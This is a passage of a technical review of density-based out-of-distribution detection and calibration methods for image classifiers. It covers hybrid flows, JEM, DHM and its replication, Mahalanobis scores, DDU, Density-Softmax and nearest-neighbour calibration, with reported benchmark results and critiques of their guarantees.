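They also prove that a nearly exact density can't guarantee protection against attacks. In their example, class A lies almost entirely in a thin shell around a ball. A small share of it lies inside the ball, where class B is rarer still. The model spreads class A evenly over the ball and the shell. In high dimensions the shell contains almost all of their combined volume, so the model's KL divergence from the true distribution is tiny. But the model gives class A so little density inside the ball that it confidently assigns the whole ball to class B. An attacker can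 push a typical member of class A a short distance inwards, which makes the prediction wrong and raises the likelihood.

#### A generative classifier for ImageNet

*Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, 2020) scaled the approach up to ImageNet. Its invertible network follows the layout of a ResNet-50 but needs about twice as much computation. The loss multiplies the classification term by β, so a large β corresponds to a small w.

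The overconfidence score in the table is the error rate among predictions with at least 99.7% confidence, divided by 0.3%, the highest error rate consistent with that confidence.

| Model | BPD | Accuracy, % | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density only (β = 0) | 2.59 | – | – |
| β = 1 | 4.34 | 67.3 | 3.87 |
| β = 8 | 12.35 | 74.6 | 4.73 |
| β = 32 | 22.68 | 76.2 | 4.94 |
| Classification only (β = ∞) | 47.01 | 76.3 | 5.12 |
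| ResNet-50 | – | 77.4 | 6.75 |

The ResNet-50 is wrong on about 2.0% of its most confident predictions, and the β = 1 model on about 1.2%. The invertible network already scores 5.12 without a density term, so the term accounts for less than half of this improvement. Adding it lowers accuracy by nine percentage points.

Training with the density term changes this model's confidence on familiar images, while a separate test detects unfamiliar ones. Mackowiak and colleagues report that the model detects OOD inputs naturally, but they use a typicality test, which can succeed even when OOD images get higher likelihoods than familiar ones. The class densities do show whether an uncertain image fits two classes well or fits neither, information that softmax discards.

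### A density in the logits

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, obtained a density from an ordinary classifier without adding a flow. Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, and their Joint Energy-based Model (JEM) uses that freedom to describe the image:

p(x, y) = exp(a_y) / Z  and  p(x) = Σ_k exp(a_k) / Z

where a_k is the logit of class k. Dividing one by the other gives back the usual softmax. Lowering every logit by 100 leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the density e¹⁰⁰ times lower. The constant Z makes the density integrate to one. Nobody can compute it for a deep network, so JEM has no score in bits per dimension. But Z is the same for every image, so the densities still give a ranking.

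Cross-entropy does not constrain this density, so JEM needs a second training term, which raises log Σ_k exp(a_k) on training images and lowers it on images that the model generates. JEM generates these by taking images from a stored collection of 10,000, occasionally replacing one with fresh noise, and changing their pixels in 20 small steps towards higher density, with a little noise added at each step.

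JEM classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 93.6% for the same network with ordinary training and 67.6% for a hybrid based on Glow. On CIFAR-100, the ordinary network was 74.2% accurate but highly overconfident. JEM was 72.2% accurate, and its expected calibration error was close to zero. The density term therefore changed the class probabilities, through the logits it shares with the classification term. This result applies to familiar images, which belong to one of the classes.

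The evidence on unfamiliar images is mixed. The table gives AUROCs in per cent for models trained on CIFAR-10. The last JEM score uses the slope of the log-density at the image, on the theory that the density changes quickly around a point outside the typical set.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Uniform noise | Flat image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 5 | 55 | 57 | 100 | 0 |
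| JEM, density | 67 | 67 | 75 | 100 | 51 |
| JEM, slope of log-density | 83 | 82 | 79 | 100 | 75 |
| JEM, confidence | 89 | 87 | 79 | 41 | 84 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 93 | 85 | 62 | 97 | 99 |

JEM's density no longer ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10 images, which is an improvement on Glow, but an ordinary classifier's confidence detects house numbers much better. JEM also still seems to give somewhat higher density to simple images. Among its own samples of a given class, those with the highest density had white backgrounds and centred objects, while those with the lowest had colourful, forest-like backgrounds.

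A model can assign an image a very low density and still classify it with high confidence, unless a further rule connects density to confidence. In the column for uniform noise, JEM's density separates noise from CIFAR-10 images perfectly, but its confidence has an AUROC of 41%, so it tends to be more confident about noise than about the CIFAR-10 images. The ordinary classifier's confidence has an AUROC of 97%.

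Training JEM is also difficult. Grathwohl and colleagues report that their models regularly diverged and that they had to restart them, often from a saved copy with a different random seed. The models diverged because generated images occasionally had extremely low density, which produced gradients orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Clipping the gradients or ignoring such images either failed to stabilize training or made the model worse. Lower learning rates and more sampling steps helped, but they slowed learning. Because nobody can compute the likelihood, it is also hard to check whether the density is improving.

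### A flow on features shared with the classifier

The 2019 invertible hybrid feeds the flow's output to the classifier. In OpenHybrid, Zhang and colleagues instead used an encoder, which need not be invertible, to reduce each image to 512 features, and passed these to both a classifier and a flow. The loss is the cross-entropy plus the flow's negative log-density divided by 512. If the density falls below a threshold set from the training images, the system labels the image "unknown". Otherwise it outputs the classifier's prediction unchanged.

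When trained on CIFAR-10, OpenHybrid detected SVHN with an AUROC of 99.8%, and almost all the house numbers had lower densities than the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 95.1% against CIFAR-100, and 85.6% when the model was trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against CIFAR-10. In the test with withheld CIFAR-10 classes, it was 95.0%, compared with 67.7% for softmax confidence. The team credits the shared features with removing the inversion. They suggest, but say they can't prove, that the encoder gathers varied images into a shape that suits a flow with a single Gaussian. Joint training also worked better than fitting the flow to an already trained encoder. On CIFAR-10, the F-score, which combines missed detections and false alarms, was 0.865 with joint training and 0.791 without it.

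However, OpenHybrid models the density of the features rather than of the images. In an invertible flow, the log-determinant lowers the likelihood when the model squeezes images together. An ordinary encoder has no such term. If it halves all 512 features and the flow adjusts, the log-density for every training image rises by 512 bits. The classifier can double its weights to compensate, so the cross-entropy doesn't change. The objective therefore rewards shrinking the features without limit, even if they describe images no better.

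Cao and Zhang (2022) tried to close this gap in *Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Their Deep Hybrid Model (DHM) has the same layout, with a stronger encoder and w = 0.06, and limits how much the encoder can stretch or shrink distances. The encoder consists of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g multiplies distances by at most β, with β below 1, the whole block multiplies them by between 1 − β and 1 + β, so it can't map two different inputs to the same output. Spectral normalization enforces such a limit by scaling down each layer's weights whenever their largest stretching factor exceeds a bound. If volumes barely change, the density of the features should be close to the density of the image.

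This argument depends on demanding conditions. The theorem requires a bound on stretching of less than 1, but Cao and Zhang set the bound at 6 for images, arguing that their quick estimate greatly overstates the stretching in convolutional layers. The theorem's requirement therefore isn't guaranteed to hold. The encoder also has fewer outputs than an image has pixel values, so it can preserve volumes only if the images lie on a low-dimensional surface. Images of house numbers needn't lie on the same surface as CIFAR-10 images.

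Over ten training runs, the DHM's reported AUROC averaged 100.0% for CIFAR-10 against both SVHN and CIFAR-100, for CIFAR-100 against both SVHN and CIFAR-10, and for a set of text queries. Without spectral normalization, the averages for CIFAR-10 were 99.8% against SVHN and 95.1% against CIFAR-100, and individual runs ranged from below 90% to 100%.

The density hardly altered the DHM's class probabilities. Its expected calibration error on CIFAR-10 was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the ordinary classifier. The model outputs the density as a separate measure of uncertainty, alone or multiplied by the softmax confidence. That product can flag an input for rejection, but it is not the probability that the prediction is right.

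### The attempt to reproduce 100% detection

Cao and Zhang published no code. In *Revisiting Deep Hybrid Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Schlumbom and Frank (2025) rebuilt the DHM from the paper, filled the gaps in its description and released their version. It detected unfamiliar images well but never reached 100%, and their results indicate that no detector could reach 100% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark.

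In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Hybrid Models*, a thesis on the same replication, Schlumbom (2024) gives a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on the model. Earlier researchers had found mislabelled and ambiguous images in the test sets of both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and even a few such images would prevent a perfect score. If ten of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images had the same density as a typical CIFAR-10 image, the AUROC could be at most 99.95%.

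In their replication, Schlumbom and Frank also argue that results vary so much because the design gives the classifier and the density estimator conflicting objectives. The classifier needs features that keep its classes apart, while the density term rewards the encoder for packing the features tightly, as in the example of halving them. If the density term dominates, the feature space collapses, and images that should be distinct get nearly the same features. Unfamiliar images can then have features close to those of familiar ones and receive high densities. They found that the model was highly sensitive to the balance between the two terms, and that the features collapsed without careful tuning.

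This sensitivity undermines the advice for choosing w. Cao and Zhang recommend the largest weight that doesn't reduce accuracy, because in their experiments detection depended less on w than accuracy did. OpenHybrid's AUROC also hardly changed when its developers varied the weight between 0.5 and 2, though they tried this only on MNIST. If detection can fail while accuracy stays high, someone without examples of unfamiliar images can't notice the failure.

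Schlumbom also used synthetic datasets to test the assumption that a suitably constrained encoder preserves the density of its inputs, and found that it doesn't hold. He traced one form of collapse directly to the DHM's architecture and proposed an extra penalty in the loss to counter it. He then tried the model on the practical task of telling invasive stink bugs from closely related species native to New Zealand. Detection was poor compared with results on the standard benchmarks because the species look alike.

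Freezing the classifier before fitting the density removes the conflict during training, because fitting the flow can no longer change the features. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) does this with a small flow trained for one pass over the data, and reports competitive detection on both small and large datasets.

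## Density estimates on classifier features

A density fitted after classifier training models features that are already fixed, and there are far fewer of them than pixel values. Wide ResNet-28-10, the network used in many of the experiments below, reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 640 features. These features also leave out much of the fine detail that dominates an image's likelihood but does little to identify what the image shows.

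*Understanding Classifier Mistakes with Generative Models* (Shao, Song and Ermon, 2020) tested whether low likelihood could flag the CIFAR-100 test images that a classifier gets wrong. A PixelCNN trained on the images gave almost the same likelihoods to correctly and incorrectly classified ones. A mixture of 100 Gaussians fitted to the classifier's features tended to give the misclassified images lower likelihoods. It also flagged mistakes better than a VAE and an autoregressive flow fitted to the same features, although both are more flexible models.

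The disadvantage is that a classifier may discard whatever makes an image unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier separates two kinds of fish using length as its only feature. A plastic toy of ordinary length then gets the same feature value as a real fish, and even an exact density of that feature can't tell them apart. Researchers call this feature collapse. It can occur without a density term in training, as it did in the ordinary classifier from Li and colleagues that computed much the same features for dogs as for cats.

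### One Gaussian for each class

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted a Gaussian to the features z of each class. Each class c has its own mean μ_c, and all the classes share one covariance matrix Σ:

log p(z | c) = −½ (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) + constant

Multiplying this out gives a term −½ zᵀΣ⁻¹z that is the same for every class, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. The remaining terms are linear in z, which gives the class probabilities exactly the form of a softmax layer. The cancelled term carries much of the information about how far z lies from the training data. The score of Lee and colleagues keeps it:

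M(x) = max over c of −(z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

This score is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. The distance gives more weight to differences in directions where the features vary little.

The argument doesn't show that a trained network's features are Gaussian, since other feature distributions are compatible with a softmax layer. However, assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax, which supports the Gaussian assumption.

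The table gives results in per cent for a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN house numbers. The last column is the share of SVHN images rejected at a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

| Score | AUROC | SVHN rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 89.9 | 32.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 93.9 | 54.5 |
| Mahalanobis, altered input | 98.3 | 92.3 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 98.4 | 91.5 |
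| Mahalanobis, both additions | 99.1 | 96.4 |

The density of the last layer's features alone gives a modest improvement. One addition to this method changes every pixel value slightly in the direction that raises the score, which separates the two datasets further. Another combines scores from several layers, including earlier ones that may retain detail the last layer has discarded.

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) object in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that these additions relied on held-out OOD images for tuning. Lee and colleagues report that their method keeps its performance when tuned on in-distribution images alone.

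### Constraints against feature collapse

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, tries to prevent collapse while the classifier trains. Ideally, the feature map f would satisfy a two-sided, or bi-Lipschitz, constraint for every pair of images:

K_L · d(x₁, x₂) ≤ d(f(x₁), f(x₂)) ≤ K_U · d(x₁, x₂)

The lower bound keeps the features of different images apart, while the upper bound stops small changes to an image from causing large changes in its features. DDU encourages both with residual connections and spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian with its own covariance matrix to each class. A low total density marks an image as unfamiliar. If the density is not low, the softmax shows how ambiguous the image is. DDU uses the softmax for this instead of the Gaussian mixture because the mixture that best fits the features may not give calibrated class probabilities.

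The table shows AUROCs in per cent, averaged over 25 runs. Each pair lists the training set first. TinyImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet pictures, and VGG-16 is an older network without residual connections.

| Network and score | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, softmax entropy | 94.4 | 89.4 | 77.4 | 81.5 |
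| Wide ResNet, density | 96.1 | 90.9 | 87.5 | 78.1 |
| Wide ResNet, density and spectral normalization (DDU) | 97.9 | 91.3 | 87.5 | 83.1 |
| Five Wide ResNets, entropy of averaged output | 97.7 | 92.1 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| VGG-16, softmax entropy | 85.8 | 82.5 | 76.7 | 76.4 |
| VGG-16, density and spectral normalization | 89.6 | 86.4 | 76.0 | 74.1 |

Unlike Glow's pixel density, none of these densities ranks house numbers above the training images. For the Wide ResNet, spectral normalization adds little on three of the four pairs. On the fourth, density without it does worse than softmax entropy. Mukhoti and colleagues attribute most of the difference between the Wide ResNet and VGG-16 to the residual connections. That is plausible, but VGG-16 is also the less accurate classifier, which may explain part of the difference.

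The lower bound can't hold for all images, because there are fewer features than pixel values. Pixel distance is also a poor guide to whether two images show the same thing.

*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) points out that batch normalization layers, which rescale activations, can stretch distances even when the convolutions obey the limit, and extends spectral normalization to these layers.

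*Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) gives an example in which two networks perform equally well but only one has collapsed features, so test accuracy can't reveal the collapse. Both that paper and *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (2024) argue that a small Lipschitz constant makes collapse worse because it concentrates the features around their mean. This argument is incomplete, since halving every feature also halves the constant, yet a Gaussian refitted to the halved features ranks all images in the same order. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still treats feature collapse as an obstacle for methods that use a single network.

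### Unfamiliar images and wrong predictions

A density that detects new classes may still predict mistakes poorly. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested this on CIFAR images with 15 kinds of synthetic damage at five strengths, using AUROC to measure how well a score ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced SNGP, which also uses spectral normalization but replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process that becomes less certain far from the training features.

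| Score | Damaged CIFAR-10, AUROC (%) | Damaged CIFAR-100, AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 78.2 | 76.2 |
| DDU's density | 67.3 | 63.5 |
| SNGP | 83.3 | 78.8 |
| Ensemble | 85.0 | 82.4 |

When the network labeled every pixel in simulated street scenes with changing light and rain, DDU's density scored only 46.7%, below chance, while softmax entropy scored 85.4%. The strength of DDU's constraint correlated only weakly with the quality of its scores.

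Postels and colleagues explain that features contain information unrelated to whether a prediction is correct. A noisy image of a truck can have unusual features and still be easy to classify, while a photograph that could show either a cat or a dog can have ordinary features. Even on undamaged images, the Gaussian mixture of Shao and colleagues only matched temperature-scaled confidence on one network and did worse on another. Density therefore seems more useful combined with the logits than in place of them.

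### Density-Softmax

Bui and Liu (2024), in *Density-Softmax*, put the feature density inside the softmax. Their method has five steps:

1. Train the classifier with cross-entropy plus a penalty λ(‖∇f(x)‖ − 1)². The norm is the largest factor by which a tiny change to the image can be magnified in the features. For CIFAR-10, λ is 0.0001.
2. Freeze the features and fit a small normalizing flow to those of the training images.
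3. Divide the flow's density at each feature vector by the highest density of any training image. Call the result s.
4. Retrain the last layer with its logits multiplied by s.
5. For a new image, compute s and the logits a_k, and output

p(y = k | x) = exp(s · a_k) / Σ_j exp(s · a_j)

Multiplying the logits by s is temperature scaling with a separate temperature, 1/s, for each image. When s is 1, the prediction doesn't change, and as s approaches 0, all the classes become equally likely.

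The table gives the ECE in percentage points. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 models are Wide ResNets and the ImageNet models are ResNet-50s.

| Method | CIFAR-10 test | CIFAR-10 corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 | ImageNet test | ImageNet corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 2.3 | 15.3 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 10.3 |
| SNGP | 0.7 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 1.3 | 4.5 |
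| Ensemble of four | 1.0 | 8.7 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 4.7 |
| Density-Softmax | 1.0 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

Density-Softmax is the best calibrated of the four on all three shifted sets. It takes only slightly longer per image than the plain classifier, while the ensemble takes two to three times as long. On CIFAR-100 it again has the lowest error on corrupted images, at 8.9 points compared with 23.9 for the plain classifier. On clean images, however, its error of 3.8 points is worse than the ensemble's 2.1.

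Bui and Liu left out methods that recalibrate a classifier after training, so their plain classifier had no temperature scaling. Mukhoti and colleagues tested a plain Wide ResNet with temperature scaling, and it had an ECE of 0.85 points on CIFAR-10. The training details differ, but on clean images one fitted temperature seems to calibrate a classifier as well as the density does.

On corrupted images, ECE fell by 9.3 points, partly because accuracy rose from 76.1% to 79.2%. A positive s can't change which class has the largest logit, so the accuracy gain must come from the gradient penalty and the retrained last layer. If both classifiers are overconfident at every confidence level, that gain accounts for 3.1 of the 9.3 points.

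In the ablation, a version with the density but no gradient penalty had an ECE of 8.6 points on corrupted images, so most of the reduction doesn't require the penalty. A much stronger penalty, λ = 1, lowered the ECE to 3.9 points but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 96.0% to 95.0%. Removing the density raised the ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images from about 1 point to 3.

#### The rescaling step

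Dividing by the highest training density should cause problems in 640 dimensions. If the features followed a standard Gaussian, the average squared distance from the centre would be 640, but the smallest among 50,000 training points would be about 500. An average training image would then have s = exp(−70), or about 10⁻³⁰, and a classifier with ordinary logits would give every class a probability of 10%. Retraining the last layer to use larger weights couldn't fix this, because two ordinary images would still typically differ in s by a factor of hundreds of millions.

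This evidently didn't happen. One version in the ablation skipped the retraining and still had an ECE of 1.7 points at 94.8% accuracy, so s must have been fairly close to 1 for most test images. Either the flow's density varied far less than a Gaussian's, or Bui and Liu compressed it further. They list a "scale range" among their settings but don't explain it.

The formula also does not keep s below 1 for new images. If an unfamiliar image lands where the feature density is higher than at any training image, s exceeds 1 and the method raises the classifier's confidence. A feature density inverted like Glow's pixel density would therefore make overconfidence worse. Bui and Liu acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the density.

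#### Overshooting

Bui and Liu state that if a classifier is overconfident in every confidence bin, Density-Softmax can't have a higher ECE than ordinary softmax. They show that multiplying the logits by s lowers confidence without changing accuracy, and conclude that the gap between the two shrinks. But confidence can fall so far below accuracy that the gap grows. A ten-class classifier with 96% accuracy and near-zero logits has a confidence of about 10%, so its ECE is about 86 percentage points.

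Even a moderate s can make calibration worse. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 98.3% on every image and an accuracy of 96%, and the nine other classes share the remaining probability equally. An s of 0.86 calibrates it perfectly, but any s below 0.78 leaves it worse calibrated than before. Density-Softmax reduced ECE on the datasets tested, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will do so on others.

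The claim that Density-Softmax solves the minimax problem behind the mixture rule also holds only when s is 1 or 0. If the probability that the image is familiar is 50%, the mixture rule reduces a confidence of 0.99 to 0.55, whereas Density-Softmax with s = 0.5 multiplies the logits by 0.5 and reduces it to 0.77. Moreover, s is a ratio of densities, and the method does not ensure that it equals the probability that the image is familiar.

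#### Distance in features

The other guarantee is that predictions become uniform as features move infinitely far from the training features, because the flow's density falls to zero there. This doesn't cover an unfamiliar image whose features are close to the training features. The constraint in step 1 doesn't prevent that overlap, because it is meant to enforce only the upper bound in the bi-Lipschitz condition, which even a network that maps every image to the same features satisfies.

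Bui and Liu say that their guarantee applies only to features, and that they can't verify whether the upper bound holds. With the penalty, their estimate of the largest possible stretching factor fell from 4.5 million to 2.8 million, but the target is 1. The estimate is an upper bound, so the true factor may be far smaller.

#### Corrupted images and new classes

A ten-class classifier's confidence on a corrupted image of a truck should fall only as far as its accuracy does, but its confidence on an image of a house number should fall to the minimum of 10%. Lowering a confidence of 99% to 79%, roughly the accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, requires an s of 0.52, while lowering it to 11% requires an s of 0.016. Density-Softmax can do both only if the density separates corrupted images of familiar classes from images of new classes by the right amount, and ECE on corrupted images doesn't measure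 that separation.

Bui and Liu tested how well models trained on CIFAR-100 detect images from new classes. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes what fraction of detections are correct as the detector catches more unfamiliar images.

| Method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier | 0.882 | 0.745 |
| DDU | 0.890 | 0.797 |
| SNGP | 0.923 | 0.801 |
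| Density-Softmax | 0.910 | 0.804 |

Density-Softmax improves on the plain classifier, but by about as much as methods that don't use a density in the softmax. These results are rankings, so they don't show whether its confidence on images of house numbers is low enough to trust.

### Scaling by distance to nearest neighbours

Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, avoid fitting a density model. Their Density-Aware Calibration (DAC) computes the features of an image at each layer l and measures the distance s_l to its k-th nearest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10. A large distance indicates a low density. DAC then divides the logits by

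S(x) = w₁s₁ + … + w_L s_L + w₀

The layer weights can't be negative, so greater distance never raises confidence. DAC fits the weights on held-out familiar images by minimizing the squared error of the class probabilities, which penalizes overshooting on those images. It also normalizes the features, so the distances between them are bounded and S can't grow arbitrarily large as 1/s can. The classifier needs no retraining, and users can apply another calibration method afterwards.

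The table gives ECE in percentage points, averaged from clean images to the strongest corruption.

| Training set and network | Uncalibrated | Temperature scaling | DAC and temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.4 | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.8 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 3.8 | 4.2 | 3.8 |

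Tomani and colleagues combined DAC with five calibration methods on twelve networks, and it lowered the error in 59 of the 60 combinations, but by widely varying amounts. For the CIFAR-10 network, a single temperature removed 14.3 points of error and DAC removed another 0.5. This is a reason for caution about Density-Softmax's results, which compare it with an uncalibrated classifier.

### Independent tests and newer methods

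In *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024) compared both methods on text. They trained a language model to tell positive from negative film reviews and also tested it on restaurant reviews. Their own method, kNN-UE, uses the distances to nearby training examples and the share of those examples with the predicted label.

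| Method | ECE on film reviews | ECE on restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 4.42 | 4.69 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.10 | 5.10 |
| Density-Softmax | 4.23 | 4.99 |
| DAC | 1.51 | 2.35 |
| kNN-UE without labels | 1.33 | 2.23 |
| kNN-UE | 0.95 | 1.45 |

Density-Softmax made almost no difference here, while DAC at least halved the error. The test may not be entirely fair to Density-Softmax, because Hashimoto and colleagues describe its factor as a normalized log-likelihood, whereas Bui and Liu divide densities. The neighbours' labels help because a dense region can contain examples of both classes, which density alone can't show.

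The broadest comparison for images is *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, such as a change of scanner in mammography or of region in wildlife photographs. They tested DAC in combination with other calibration methods and found that recent methods designed for shifted data aren't necessarily much better than simpler ones. For single models, adding a few images unrelated to the task (photographs of textures) to the calibration set helped most, and it helped with every calibration method they tried. Better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar data.

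In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which used satellite images, one model still had an ECE of about 40 percentage points under heavy cloud after its temperature was fitted on clear images. A Gaussian-process output layer, similar in principle to SNGP's, roughly halved overconfidence under heavy cloud at about the same accuracy.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) uses normalizing flows again, this time for 3D object detection. It measures how far the log-density of an object's features is from its usual value, in standardized units, and uses that number to adjust the temperature. Using the log-density avoids the enormous ratios between densities in hundreds of dimensions. Like DAC, the method fits the strength of the adjustment on a calibration set, so the size of the correction is an extrapolation for objects unlike any in that set.
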